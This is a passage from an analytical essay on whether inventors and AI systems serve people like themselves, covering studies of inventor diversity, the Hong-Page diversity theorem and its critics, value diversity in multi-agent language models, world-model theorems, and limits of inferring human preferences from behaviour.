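Uᵢⱼ = wⱼ + ρaᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here w is the pay, a is how well the technology fits the views of the inventor's party, ρ is how much that fit matters to inventors, and e covers personal circumstances. When two projects pay the same, politics can decide which one an inventor chooses, but enough extra pay for the other project can outweigh politics.

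However, inventors might choose technologies that fit their party's views for two reasons. They may want to work on problems they think are important, or inventors from different parties may expect different technologies to be profitable. A Democrat who expects the government to tax carbon heavily could enter climate technology purely for the money. The patent data can't separate these motives, so they don't show that the whole gap comes from inventors caring about different problems.

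Still, familiarity with the need seems unlikely to explain much of the gap between the parties. Among men alone, Democrats were 32% more likely than Republicans to patent technologies for women's health, though men in neither party have first-hand experience of a difficult pregnancy. The party gaps also widened as American politics became more polarised, even among inventors born before 1962, who were already well into their working lives. Their upbringing had not changed, so it is more likely that they changed their minds about what was worth doing or what they expected to be profitable. Men's contact with women could also have changed, but that is unlikely to explain the growing gap in weapons.

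### How far the market decides

The traditional view in economics is that inventors pursue whatever is profitable, whoever they are. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, tested this with the drug industry. They needed changes in demand that drug research had not caused, so they used population trends. When a large generation reaches the age at which people develop arthritis, for example, the market for arthritis drugs grows whether or not researchers have made any progress. In their January 2004 draft, a 1% larger potential market attracted about 5% more new non-generic drugs. The published abstract also reports a large effect but gives no figure.

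A drug company can respond to such a change without employing anyone who has arthritis. This is good evidence that inventors also serve needs they don't know personally, and it fits the finding that all-male teams make apps that women use. Public money can have a similar effect. Einiö and colleagues note that the link between inventors' gender and the focus of their patents weakened over time in the life sciences, possibly because funders were promoting research on women's health.

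Markets may have less influence on earlier stages of research. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins studied Medicare Part D, which expanded prescription drug cover for older Americans, and found no causal effect of the larger market on biomedical research over the following decade. Scientists who choose what to investigate long before there is anything to sell probably rely more on their own sense of what matters.

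Market size also doesn't explain the differences between inventors well. Dossi and Morando compared people in the same county and broad field, who presumably faced similar demand. The Finnish men who moved towards female customers didn't earn more as a result. In the growth model, unequal spending power accounts for almost none of the cost-of-living gap between men and women, but about a third of the gap between the richest and poorest fifths, because their incomes differ far more.

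Sometimes the two accounts predict the same thing. Dossi and Morando cite Moscona and Sastry's finding that inventors disproportionately patent technologies against pathogens common in their own country. The inventors may know those diseases better or care more about their neighbours, but they may also be selling to the nearest customers.

Most likely, demand has a large influence on how much effort goes into meeting a need, while inventors' backgrounds and beliefs influence who notices the need and who chooses to work on it. Backgrounds and beliefs should matter most when several projects offer similar rewards, or when nobody yet knows what customers will pay, as is often the case with new products.

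### What carries over to AI

A language model's training text comes from far more groups of people than any inventor could meet. The model can learn from this text that many women dislike a product, or how families economise, without having had female classmates or a poor childhood. For needs that people have written about, unfamiliarity should limit such a model less than it limits most human inventors.

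But sticky information remains hard to transfer, even to a model trained on a lot of text. The patient with the torch by her bed may never have written about it, and people who are old, ill or unable to read well probably leave less text than others. A system could obtain some of this information more easily by interviewing thousands of patients cheaply. It would still need the right questions, and finding needs that patients have stopped noticing might require somebody to watch them use the machine.

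Wide reading also doesn't determine which needs a system will serve. The inventors whom Dossi and Morando compared had similar skills but chose different problems. A model with equally good information about every group's needs would still have to put some first, and that ranking would come from its training or from whoever gave it the task.

The human results don't show how unequal an AI system's priorities would be, because a model has no party registration or childhood and won't necessarily favour people who resemble its developers. But researchers can give the same model the same task many times, so they can separate familiarity from priorities more cleanly in a model than in a person. Suppose the dialysis company's system designs a machine with an alarm that patients with poor hearing often miss. The company could repeat the task with the same goal but add interviews with those patients.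 If the alarm improves, the system probably lacked information about their needs. If it improves only when the company says that these patients matter as much as everyone else, the system probably had enough information already but gave them too little weight.

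## Does a variety of perspectives make groups, or AI systems, better at solving problems?

If inventors tend to serve people like themselves, a more varied group of inventors should notice more needs. Some writers on AI safety go further and argue that general intelligence requires the ability to deal with people's many conflicting values and ways of life, so a narrow group of builders limits what AI can do. Engineers and scientists from a few technology hubs build most advanced AI, and very few farmers, social workers or historians take part. These writers expect the builders' blind spots to make their systems fail for people who live differently, much as medical research centred on men's bodies has harmed women.

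One objection is that useful technology has rarely needed a broad set of builders. Farmers didn't design radios or computers because they were busy farming, not because anyone excluded them, and engineers built what farmers, companies and armies would pay for. Defenders of the claim reply that a radio did not pick up its inventor's opinions, whereas a language model learns from people's ratings what counts as harmful or helpful and applies those lessons to people the raters never met. Another objection is that the model's broad training text may already supply the perspectives its builders lack, although later training affects which of them appear in its answers.

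It is also unclear what navigating pluralism would involve. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Suppose patients ask a model whether to have dialysis at home. The model has "Overton" pluralism if it sets out every reasonable answer. It has "steerable" pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a given point of view, such as that of a patient who lives alone. It has "distributional" pluralism if its answers vary as people's do, so if 60% of patients prefer home treatment, it favours home treatment about 60% of the time. All three mainly require value knowledge, and in principle a model could have them regardless of who built it.

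The claim about builders therefore needs separate evidence that varied groups solve problems better. Its supporters can point to a widely cited mathematical model.

### Ten random problem solvers against the ten best

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between hiring the 20 highest scorers and hiring 20 people at random. They argue that the random group can be the better choice.

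Their main evidence is a computer simulation with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each point is a possible solution to a problem, and its value is how good the solution is. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. The solver (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, and repeats the cycle. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points.

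A group works as a relay. The first member searches until it gets stuck, the second continues from there, and so on around the group until nobody can find an improvement. In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 when they worked alone, compared with 85.6 for ten random ones. As groups, the best reached 93.2 and the random ones 94.7. The random group also won on average when Hong and Page repeated the experiment 50 times with each of these settings:

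| Group | Longest possible step | Average score of best solvers | Average score of random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group does better because a group gets stuck only at a point where all its members are stuck. The best solvers tend to use the same few steps, which happen to suit that circle, so they get stuck in many of the same places. A random group has more steps to try. The random group's advantage is smaller with 20 solvers, partly because the 20 best are more varied than the ten best.

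### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also offer a theorem to explain the simulation. It makes four main assumptions about a population of problem solvers:

1. A solver never exchanges a solution for a worse one.
2. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the population can improve on it.
4. One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

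Suppose we draw solvers at random from this population, allowing repeats. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger number N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ out of N randomly drawn solvers.

In the proof, let m be the probability of drawing the least likely solver. By the third assumption, every wrong solution can be improved by at least one solver, so the probability that a randomly drawn solver gets stuck at a given wrong solution is at most 1 − m. The probability that n independently drawn solvers all get stuck at that solution is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. If there are K possible solutions, the probability that the solvers could all get stuck at the same wrong solution, whichever it is, is at most K(1 − m)ⁿ. This bound shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so a large enough random group will almost certainly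 find the best solution.

The other part concerns the group of the best solvers. As N grows, the draw contains more copies of the single best solver, until the top N₁ are all copies of it. Copies get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than one copy alone. By the second assumption, the best solver sometimes fails, so the group does too.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

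In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls the theorem trivial and illustrates it with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers (the chance that any is missing is below one in a thousand). If the die is rolled 10,000 times and the best fifty results are picked, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. Unsurprisingly, all six solvers together do better than fifty copies of one. But employers do not choose among copies of the same applicant, and the theorem does not cover choosing ten different people from a thousand.

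Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem. It needs an extra condition to deal with ties, because a solver could move between two equally good solutions without improving anything. She reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity, since computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. Groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She added that the measure only counts how often two lists of steps disagree, so one could just as well call it "hostility" and conclude that employers should hire people who dislike each other.

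*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but credits her discussion of randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, accept that the theorem needs a condition about ties but reject her explanation of the simulation. Hong and Page's measure compares two lists of step lengths position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same step lengths. Grim and colleagues instead built groups non-randomly to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defends Hong and Page's original explanation and attributes the confusion to unclear measures of diversity.

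The replies seem right about the simulation, where more kinds of step do appear to help. They defend the theorem less convincingly as a guide to hiring, because its proof still depends on clones. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) similarly argues that the conclusion follows trivially from the premises, and offers a rival "Ability Trumps Diversity" theorem.

### When the best group wins

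Grim and colleagues also repeated the original simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 different circles. The random group won 97.6% of the time, with an average score of 94.82 against 92.53 for the group of best solvers. But they doubt that the "best" solvers deserve to be called experts. An expert on the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's. The values on the circles are completely random, so a solver's success on one circle is luck and doesn't predict how it will do on another. On one circle, all nine of the best solvers used the steps 4 and 12, while on the next two, none of them used either.

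To model such expertise, the researchers made the circles smoother by setting random values only at some points and drawing straight lines between them, so that neighbouring solutions were about equally good. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, the group of the best solvers did better. The margin was small (0.760 against 0.756 in one case) but consistent. On these circles, a solver's success did carry over from one problem to the next. The random group did better again when solvers could take longer steps, for example steps of up to 24 places when the random points were about eight places apart.

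Variety helps most when a problem is irregular and has many possible approaches. Developing a new kind of medical device may be like that in some respects, but a good kidney specialist's knowledge surely carries over from one device to another. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show if or when diversity beats ability. The evidence from people is mixed too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues that confirmed the prediction when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

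### Different methods for the same goal

All the solvers in Hong and Page's model have the same goal, which is the model's most important feature for the pluralism claim. A single function V assigns every solution a value, such as the efficiency of an engine, and the solvers differ only in how they look for a higher value. In *Making the Difference*, which applies the same reasoning to companies, Page attributes the benefits of diversity to "diverse tools".

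The relay can break down if the members have different values. Suppose one designer of dialysis machines cares most about quiet and another about short sessions. The first makes the machine quieter but slower, the second makes it faster but louder, and the first changes it back. Each change is an improvement by its designer's own standard, but the search never ends. The theorem's first assumption rules this out because it requires that no solver make the solution worse by the shared standard.

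Different values could still help indirectly. Hong and Page think it plausible that people's experiences, training and preferences shape how they solve problems. A designer who cares about sleep may have learned a lot about pump noise, which would be useful to a colleague who doesn't share that concern. Hong and Page also warn that groups with varied identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

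The model takes V as given, so it leaves out the step in open-ended work where somebody decides what counts as a good result. It therefore can't be evidence that problem solvers need to understand anyone's values. If anything, a group in the model could succeed without that understanding, since its members only have to recognise which solution scores higher on V.

### Evidence from science and other creative work

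Real groups have no function that scores every idea, so researchers have to use substitute measures of success. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues studied the theses of about 1.2 million people who received US doctorates between 1977 and 2015. Software extracted the main concepts from each thesis and recorded which pairs nobody had linked before. One thesis, for example, was the first to link HIV with monkeys. The median thesis introduced four new links, and about half of all new links never appeared again.

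The researchers found that women and non-white students introduced more new links than men and white students in the same discipline, institution and year. Other scholars took up those links less often. The researchers could explain part of the lower uptake of women's links: women tended to connect more distant concepts, which are harder for an established field to absorb. Even after allowing for the novelty and uptake of their work, students whose gender was in the minority in their discipline had about 5% lower odds of becoming research faculty, and those whose race was in the minority had 25% lower odds.

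A new link isn't necessarily a good one, so low uptake could mean either that scholars overlooked a good idea or that the idea was weak. Unfair treatment is more plausible because the career gap was larger among students whose links others had used a lot. The study concerns individual students, so it doesn't show that mixed groups solve problems better.

Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (2026), in *The Innovation Recognition Paradox*, compared two kinds of novelty in 261,452 papers by single authors in the United States. Women's papers more often cited surprising combinations of sources from different disciplines, while men's more often combined concepts within a field in surprising ways. The second kind is closer to what Hofstra and colleagues measured, but here men scored slightly higher. Earlier studies of new combinations of concepts had also disagreed, with women ahead in patents and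 in doctoral theses as a whole but behind in biomedical theses. It therefore seems safer to say that men and women innovate somewhat differently than to say that either group innovates more.

Variety in where researchers come from also has mixed results. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* examined the geographic diversity of research teams and the diversity of their members' regions of origin. Geographic diversity was more consistently linked to citations, and the topics that attracted more diverse teams were not more highly cited. Citations measure a paper's visibility rather than its originality, and the study notes other evidence that international teams tend to produce less novel work, perhaps because communication problems may lead them to choose safer projects.

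*Subjective Perspectives within Learned Representations Predict High-Impact Innovation* (Cao, Pan and Evans, 2025) may help explain why the results vary so much. Cao, Pan and Evans used data on millions of people who had worked on scientific papers, patents, start-ups, films or Wikipedia articles. For each field, they mapped concepts so that related ideas were close together, then placed people on the map according to their earlier work. A team has high background diversity if its members' past work is far apart on the map, and high perspective diversity if they approach the new project from different directions. For example, two kidney researchers with similar backgrounds could come to a project on home dialysis from opposite sides, one from work on infections and the other from work on pumps.

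In all five fields, teams with more diverse perspectives did better and teams with more diverse backgrounds did worse, as measured by citations for papers and patents, funding for start-ups, ratings for films and assessed quality for Wikipedia articles. The pattern held when Cao and colleagues compared the same person's results in different teams. Because Wikipedia editors usually choose their own topics and collaborators, they also studied campaigns that recruited editors widely through banners. The results suggested that the two kinds of diversity caused at least some of the difference. A possible reason is that members with new perspectives do more of the central work. In contribution statements from 89,575 papers, these members were more likely to have generated ideas or drafted the manuscript, while those who added only a different background more often did marginal tasks such as editing.

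Cao and colleagues then simulated 240 teams of three language-model agents, giving each agent the profile of a real scientist. The teams discussed a topic and wrote about it over 20 rounds, and GPT-4o graded the results. Teams with diverse perspectives and similar backgrounds again did best. This evidence is weaker than the human data because these teams also stayed closest to the assigned topic, and GPT-4o may simply have graded them higher for that.

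These findings are some evidence against the claim that AI companies need farmers and historians on their teams. Adding a farmer to a group of machine-learning engineers would mostly increase its background diversity, which predicted worse results. But the study measured success by attention, money and ratings, not by whether the resulting products suited farmers. It also inferred people's perspectives from the subjects they had worked on, so two researchers whose perspectives were rated as very different could have the same values.

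### Do AI systems have this variety?

Having several AI models work on a problem together won't bring much of the benefit of variety if they all get stuck in the same places. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots and examined how similar the answers were, both when one model answered repeatedly and when different models answered. It concluded that language models are strikingly similar and that fixing this requires changes in training.

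Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the main results behind the hivemind claim and found the evidence weaker than it looked. In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and their answers supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed the answers in several ways, including by labelling what each one compared time to, and did not find this pattern. They also criticised the main comparison, between the similarity of answers to the same request and the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, because answers to the same request will naturally be more alike. Some of the effect survived their analysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so developers may not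 need to retrain a model to get more variety.

However, a model that gives more varied answers doesn't necessarily use more varied methods to solve problems. Its ability to write ten different metaphors for time is weak evidence that it can find ten different ways to prevent infections in dialysis patients.

AI may also reduce variety among the people who use it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics, because research that used AI concentrated on areas with plenty of data. Research that used AI also led to less follow-on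 engagement between scientists.

Scientists who adopt new tools early may be more ambitious or better funded, so AI probably didn't cause all of the individual advantage. The narrowing is easier to explain, because a scientist whose tool needs data has a good reason to work where data is plentiful, even if the most important questions are elsewhere. For example, hospitals keep detailed records of the patients they treat, but a patient's bad night at home may leave almost no record. The amount of data then becomes a proxy for importance, which can mislead even scientists who understand what matters to patients.

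### Teams of AI agents from different cultures

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured variety in values directly. They told five AI agents to answer as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and gave each of them 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values. If two agents give the answers xₖ and yₖ to question k, and Δₖ is the largest possible difference on that question, the distance between the agents is

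√(Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²) / √(ΣΔₖ²)

The system's value diversity is the average distance between all pairs of agents, multiplied by 100. Its "alignment" is a separate score for how closely each agent's answers match the most common answers in its own country. In this study, "alignment" means something like value knowledge, and the score does not measure whether a system behaves safely.

Xu and colleagues tested 18 language models, using the same model for all five agents each time. The real countries' most common answers had a diversity score of 44.07. The most diverse model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of their measured diversity, so the real gap between models and countries is probably larger. Newer models were rarely the most diverse in their family. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, below the older and smaller GPT-5 mini at 31.43. The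 researchers also tried every way of assigning the 18 models to the five agents, about 1.89 million combinations, and the most diverse mixture gained only 1.65 points.

Diversity and alignment were almost uncorrelated across the 18 models (r = −0.12). A system that matched every country perfectly would also have the right amount of diversity, but agents can be fairly close to their own countries and still too close to one another. Suppose the most common answer on a four-point scale is 1 in one country and 4 in another. If their agents answer 2 and 3, each is only one point off, but the agents differ by one point while the countries differ by three.

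With only 18 models, the correlation is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong negative relationship or a moderate positive one. The comparison also uses only the most common survey answer from each country, which leaves out disagreement within countries. The low scores are more informative. They suggest that a capable model told to represent several cultures tends to understate how much they differ, at least when it is given little more than the culture's name.

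Discussion made this worse. When agents could see one another's answers before giving their own, each moved slightly closer to its own country's answers, but the group moved towards consensus. Sorensen and colleagues had reported early evidence that standard training to make models helpful and harmless can reduce distributional pluralism, which is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread in a given population.

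Xu and colleagues also had agents divide a public budget, and the more diverse systems covered a wider range of priorities. Whether that is a better budget depends on what the residents want. A town that badly needs a clinic might be worse off spreading the money over twelve smaller projects.

### Choosing the goal

When the goal is settled, variety in methods may be enough. A developer could run many copies of a model with different instructions, and none would need to understand why the goal matters. People often make progress in a similar way. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that innovation emerges from whole societies more than from a few brilliant individuals. It cites experiments in which people accumulated good solutions without understanding why those solutions worked, as long as they were selective about whom or what they copied.

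Selective copying, however, requires some way to tell which solution is better. A stopwatch can show which pump is faster, but when patients disagree about noise, speed and independence, trying more designs for a machine won't settle how to weigh those things against each other. A system that has to decide this without instructions needs to know what different groups of patients want and recognise when they differ. Here, a variety of perspectives provides information about the goal. That gives the pluralism claim some support, although the system's builders could still be as alike as Hong and Page's ten best solvers.

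None of these studies tests how much knowledge of people's lives improves open-ended work. Cao and colleagues' simulated teams come closest, but the teams varied in the agents' scientific backgrounds rather than in this knowledge. The objection about farmers is only partly right. An AI system can design a good tractor without a farmer having helped build the system, but somebody has to find out what farmers want from a tractor, and if the work is open-ended, the system has to do that itself.

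## How much about people's values must a capable system provably represent?

Several recent theorems make precise part of the informal argument that open-ended work requires knowing what people want, because they leave so much unsaid. The theorems show that a system that does well enough in enough different situations must contain a model of whatever its success depends on. A "model" here means any information in the system that someone could use to predict what will happen, so it need not look like a map or a list of facts.

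The "good regulator theorem", which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some ideal controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way. The response could be the same for every state. In a cold enough house, for example, an ideal controller could leave the heater on all the time. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although many people think it does.

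### Adapting to change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved something stronger. They studied an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment made up of variables that affect one another. A utility function scores the result. They made three main assumptions:

1. The agent's decision affects the score but not the environment.
2. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single rule is always best.
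3. The agent still decides well, without retraining, when someone tells it that the environment has changed in a particular way. It can do this for a change to any variable, and when the change is a random choice among several.

Under these assumptions, an observer who knew an ideal agent's decisions after every such change could reconstruct the causes and effects, with their probabilities, for everything that influences the score. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the score varies but not its average.

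The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose treatment A is better after one change to the environment and treatment B is better after another. The observer tells the agent that the first change has happened with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, then gradually raises q. An ideal agent switches from B to A when the two treatments have the same expected score. If it switches at q = 0.25, A's advantage after the first change must be three times B's advantage after the second, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. The observer knows the utility function, so each switching point gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, and enough of these equations determine them all.

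Real agents make mistakes, but if an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible by only a small amount δ, the observer can still recover an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may leave out weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge which patients are most at risk and can't make random decisions to see what happens. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

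### Pursuing distant goals

The first assumption excludes agents that change the world by acting in it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for such agents. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and rules that never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Each goal it is given is a sequence of smaller goals, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

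Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer can use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent either-or goals, which work like bets. For example, the agent must try the action 100 times and choose beforehand whether to aim for at most k occurrences of the result or more than k. The observer repeats this with different values of k. If the agent stops choosing "more than k" at around k = 30, it is acting as if the probability were about 0.3.

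If P is one half and the agent has at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 51, the estimate's error is at most 0.11. At depth 201, it is at most 0.05, or 0.07 if the agent has only half the best possible success rate. An agent that can succeed fairly often at very long tasks must therefore contain a lot of information about how the world works.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the permitted error at depth 201 and a 90% relative success rate is about 0.003, three times the probability itself. A dialysis system could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat a rare, fatal fault as though it never happened. The bound also doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues proved can be optimal even if their choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

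They also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions. It requires good performance only on average, and allows agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. One of its theorems concerns memory. Suppose two dialysis patients have identical readings today, but one mentioned a month ago that she lives alone. If the best predictions about them differ clearly, and the system's tasks often depend on such predictions, a system that does well must remember the difference.

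### When the model has to include what people want

These theorems are about environments in general, but people are part of the environment. Suppose the dialysis company scores its system by how well patients are living with their machines a year later, and the system keeps scoring well when electricity prices rise, nurses stop visiting or more patients live alone. What patients want affects this score. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, the system must represent what shapes those wishes and how they affect patients' lives, which comes close to understanding patients' values. A survey result that most patients prefer home treatment wouldn't be enough, because the system would have to predict when that preference reverses.

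If the company scores the system by sales instead, the system has to model patients' wishes only as far as they affect orders. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test.

A result in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows why it matters how people state an agent's goals. An agent may need to know how hidden facts about the world behave if its goals concern those facts, but it may not need to know them at all if its goals concern only its own observations. For example, a patient's well-being is largely hidden from a system, while the system can observe a rating.

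No current AI system comes close to handling every possible change to its environment, and open-ended work has no fixed list of states. The theorems therefore can't establish exactly what today's models represent, but they support the general claim that a system needs a richer model of people to serve them well in more varied circumstances.

### Counting the information

Researchers can also measure how much a system must know, usually in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. They proved that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment, and then learns which policy is best for a given reward function, gains exactly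 n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. The amount is the same for every reward function that varies between states. By this measure, serving patients well takes no more information than selling to them well, although the information is about different things.

A simple example shows how the choice of reward affects what a system has to know about a need. Suppose a customer needs either device A or device B, with equal probability. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is its binary entropy,

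h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Before the system acts, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the customer needs. If the system delivers the right device 90% of the time, an observer who assumes the customer needed the delivered device will be wrong 10% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is at most h(0.1), or 0.47 bits. The delivery therefore carries at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the need. It can't carry more information about the need than the system had when it chose the device, so the system must have had at least 0.53 bits, however it works inside.

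This depends on the two needs being equally common. If 95% of customers need A, a system that sends everyone A is right 95% of the time without using any information about individual customers. Nayebi's theorems require an extra assumption to rule out cases like this. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a system understands the needs of a minority.

Now suppose the developer rewards the system with ratings. For each customer, a rater approves of one device, and 80% of the time it is the one the customer needs. A system that always delivers the device the rater approves of earns an average of 1.0 per customer, while one that always delivers the device the customer needs earns 0.8. Training therefore favours a model of the raters, which is an example of Goodhart's law. If a system follows the ratings perfectly, its deliveries carry one bit about the rater's opinion but only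 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28 bits about the customer's need. If the raters were right 95% of the time, the deliveries would carry 0.71 bits about the need.

These figures are minimums, and the system may represent more. Suppose the raters are wrong only when the unsuitable device has the glossier brochure. The system might predict the ratings by inferring what the customer needs and then comparing the brochures. It would then represent every customer's need correctly and still send one in five customers the wrong device.

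### One behaviour, opposite values

A system that could predict everything a person would do might still not know what she values. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from someone's behaviour the rewards they are pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, recognised that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, if every outcome is worth zero, all behaviour is optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives.

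Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another kind, in which an amount is subtracted from a person's reward when she enters each situation and added back when she leaves. With suitable discounting over time, these changes cancel out and her behaviour stays the same, so no amount of data about that behaviour could reveal whether they exist. Watching people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments differ enough, a learner can apply what it has inferred to new ones, even if it can't identify the reward completely.

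These methods assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which includes all her biases and turns R into behaviour, the only thing an observer sees.

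The obvious explanation for a dialysis patient skipping her Friday session every week is that she values a free evening more than the treatment and acts accordingly. But her behaviour also fits the opposite values, −R, if she has an anti-rational planner that always picks what she wants least, in which case she loves the clinic and hates her free evenings. It also fits a patient who wants nothing at all and skips Fridays out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer, or in other places, would not show which is right.

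For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward. An assistant that tries to help the patient without assuming anything about her rationality could therefore do great harm. Whatever it does, some reward function consistent with everything she has done makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

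### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain the patient's behaviour must together generate it, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

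The absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. The first consists of the program for the patient's behaviour, a few lines that give a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This describes a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what she does. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner gives the anti-rational version, which is barely longer. The habit explanation needs only the program for her behaviour and a reward of zero.

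A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate the patient's wishes from her mistakes and specify how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would need many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

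Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation would at best roughly tie with the absurd ones on simplicity, because it also has to generate the behaviour and so can't be much shorter. And whatever the correct values are, reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation of almost the same length.

### Adding what people know about each other

People judge one another's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake. They propose building some of them into AI systems. For example, a system might assume that people choose worse when they are exhausted. If the patient attends on Fridays when she is rested and skips Fridays when she is tired, the system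 would infer that she wants the treatment.

The company could also ask her. Her answer would be useful only to someone who assumes that people usually mean what they say. Formally, an answer is another piece of behaviour, and an anti-rational patient might also say the opposite of what she wants. A more realistic problem is that people's answers about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

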